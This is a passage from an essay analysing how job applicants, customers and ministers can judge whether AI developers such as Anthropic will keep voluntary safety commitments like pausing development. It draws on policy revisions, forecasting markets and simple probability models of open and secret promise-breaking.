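A prospective employee can ask whether the job would be worth taking without the pause commitment. If it wouldn't be, a 0.29 chance is too low to justify taking it. If it would, the employee can take the job and hedge by saving enough money to resign and writing down beforehand which events would justify resigning. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. They could also tell Anthropic, in writing, which promise persuaded them. That would make the promise a little more embarrassing to drop and provide the evidence of reliance that Karnofsky found scarce.

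Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention" to reassure them that sensitive information is safe. In May 2026, however, it said it had begun a major project to change its retention practices for certain future models, for safety reasons. A hospital that chose Anthropic's models because of this policy faces a close decision. It could rely on the policy if it put the probability that Anthropic will keep it at 0.70, but not at 0.65. A contract term would cost the hospital little, and Anthropic's announcement is a reason to ask for one now.

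Customers may also need to prepare for a developer to keep its promise to pause. Amodei said that Anthropic's recent delays had pushed back some model launches, so a business whose plans depend on the next model should have a second supplier or a version of its product that works with the current model.

### When to look again

An estimate made in January may be badly wrong by June, and people tend to keep using it because nothing forces them to check. It is safer to decide in advance which events will prompt a review.

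| Event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| The developer edits its policy, or says it will | Whether the promise will still be in force |
| Staff responsible for the promise leave | Whether anyone inside will insist that the condition has arisen |
| The developer raises money or sells shares | What stopping would now cost it |
| A rival releases a comparable or better model | Whether an escape clause now applies |
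| A date passes | Whether the developer did what it said, and how it explained any failure |

An announcement can be enough to prompt a review. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the planned rewrite on the day OpenAI disclosed it. Anyone relying on the old text could have lowered their estimate for the first link without waiting for the new text.

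Missed dates take some judgement to interpret. Anthropic planned to finish a preliminary study of extreme security measures by 15 May 2026. Ten days before that deadline, it moved the date to 30 September, explaining that other security work would do more good. Another goal, on checking that its models follow their published principles, was due on 1 October. Anthropic retired it on 19 October and admitted that it had tested its own arguments less extensively than intended. Anthropic (2026) aims not to weaken goals merely because it can't reach them, but outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that couldn't finish from one that preferred other work. The goals aren't binding, so the slips should barely change the estimate for a pause.

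EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. Anthropic may also extend its current delay that month. Publishing a framework requires little sacrifice, so doing it on time would be like the first row of the two-type table. We would learn much more from a long extension of the delay.

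### Archives and forecasts

Readers can review a policy edit only if they notice it. Anthropic helps by listing every version of its scaling policy with a marked-up comparison, but readers still have to open the comparisons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued in May 2025 that the company might have abandoned an early promise about its ASL-4 standard. Obsolete later clarified that the version page didn't highlight the change but linked to a comparison document that discussed it.

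An outside archive makes readers less dependent on a company's own summary. The Midas Project's Watchtower, which Gallagher describes, tracks both changes to the major developers' safety policies and violations of them. Violations are harder to track, because a developer can reinterpret a promise without changing its text, as xAI did when it exempted its coding model. An archive of documents would not show that kind of reinterpretation.

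Forecasting markets are an attempt to estimate the probability of the whole chain at once. In October 2023 Habryka and Evan Hubinger disagreed about whether Anthropic's security commitments would ever make it pause, and Habryka opened a play-money market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them ...*. It would pay out on "yes" if the commitments delayed the company's development of more powerful systems by at least a month. An earlier copy of the market's page shows a 21% chance, and a later copy shows 11%. By April 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment, Mowshowitz put the chance at about zero.

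The resolution rules affect what those prices mean. When a trader asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments, the reply was that the market would resolve "no" unless the new ones were at least as strong. The price therefore covered the risk of a rewrite as well as a breach, which makes it more useful to a minister than a forecast of compliance alone. But the market counted only pauses that those commitments caused. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 was long enough to qualify, but it came after the company had withdrawn the commitments. The price could therefore be near zero even if Anthropic would still sometimes pause.

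Another trader worried that a token pause of a month or two would count, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the safety problems at about 5%. The market's judges were also close to the subject. Habryka and Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, were to agree on the answer. If they disagreed, they would ask other people, including Karnofsky, who later led the revision. The market used play money and had few traders, so it is better evidence of what some informed people thought than of the true odds.

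Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing ...* asked whether any of the three would pause all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. Its 82 forecasters put the probability at 5%. OpenAI's partial pause came in August, more than seven months after the deadline, so a forecaster could have correctly answered "no" and still been surprised by it. Anyone using such a figure should check that its dates and definition match the promise.

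Dated forecasts also help people learn whose judgement to trust. After Anthropic's revision, many critics said they had expected it, but a commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* looked for earlier predictions to support one such claim and found none. Mowshowitz could point to his bets on "no". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had a stronger claim because they wrote in July 2024 that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". A minister's office could record each of its own estimates with the date and the reasons.

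### Responding to an honest revision

Karnofsky argues against punishing a developer merely for openly revising or withdrawing a promise, because punishment makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known that people would see later changes as dishonourable. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but replies that people's anger at broken commitments was the intended means of enforcing them.

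Both arguments are sound, because punishment deters developers from breaking a promise and also from admitting that they have. An invented example shows how to balance the two effects. A developer that wants to escape a promise can say so and accept a penalty, or break it secretly and face a penalty of 4 if caught. If the chance of being caught is 0.5, the average penalty for secrecy is 2. If outsiders impose a penalty of 3 for openly dropping a promise, they will get more secret breaches, and if they impose none, developers can drop promises without consequence. A penalty of 1 discourages developers from dropping promises and, because it is below 2, also discourages them from breaking promises secretly.

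Better checking allows heavier penalties for open revisions. If archives and evaluators inside the company raise the chance of detection to 0.9, the expected penalty for a secret revision is 3.6, so a developer would still do better to revise openly, even with a penalty of 3.

A developer can also avoid both penalties by never promising anything. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously. A scorecard can correct for this by ranking a company that never promised a safeguard below one that promised it, then withdrew the promise and explained why.

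The size of the penalty should also depend on how early the developer disclosed that the commitment might change. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He defends making it before the last possible moment because he thought waiting until then would look much worse. But Drake Thomas says discussion of something like the new policy was widely visible to staff as early as January 2025. Outsiders went on relying on the old text for another 13 months. Anthropic deserves credit for explaining itself before a model made the change necessary, but less credit for its timing. In early 2025, it could have announced that the commitment was under review. Ministers and job applicants could then have lowered their estimates, and the company would not have been committed to any particular change.

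In the two-type model, a committed developer might revise a promise early and openly with probability 0.3, and an opportunist with probability 0.5. Seeing such a revision would lower the estimated probability that the developer is committed from 0.5 to 0.38. If the probabilities of quietly deleting the promise just before it falls due are 0.05 for a committed developer and 0.4 for an opportunist, a deletion would lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.11. Habryka and Mowshowitz also want Anthropic to stop calling its new undertakings commitments and say that it is "intending" to do them. Listeners can likewise treat the company's next pause promise as a stated intention until it has kept one to its own disadvantage.

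If the developer drops its promise, even for good reasons, a minister who relied on it may need a law instead. In the minister's example, the chance of a pause would fall from 29% to 10%, the chance that the developer would stop without the commitment.
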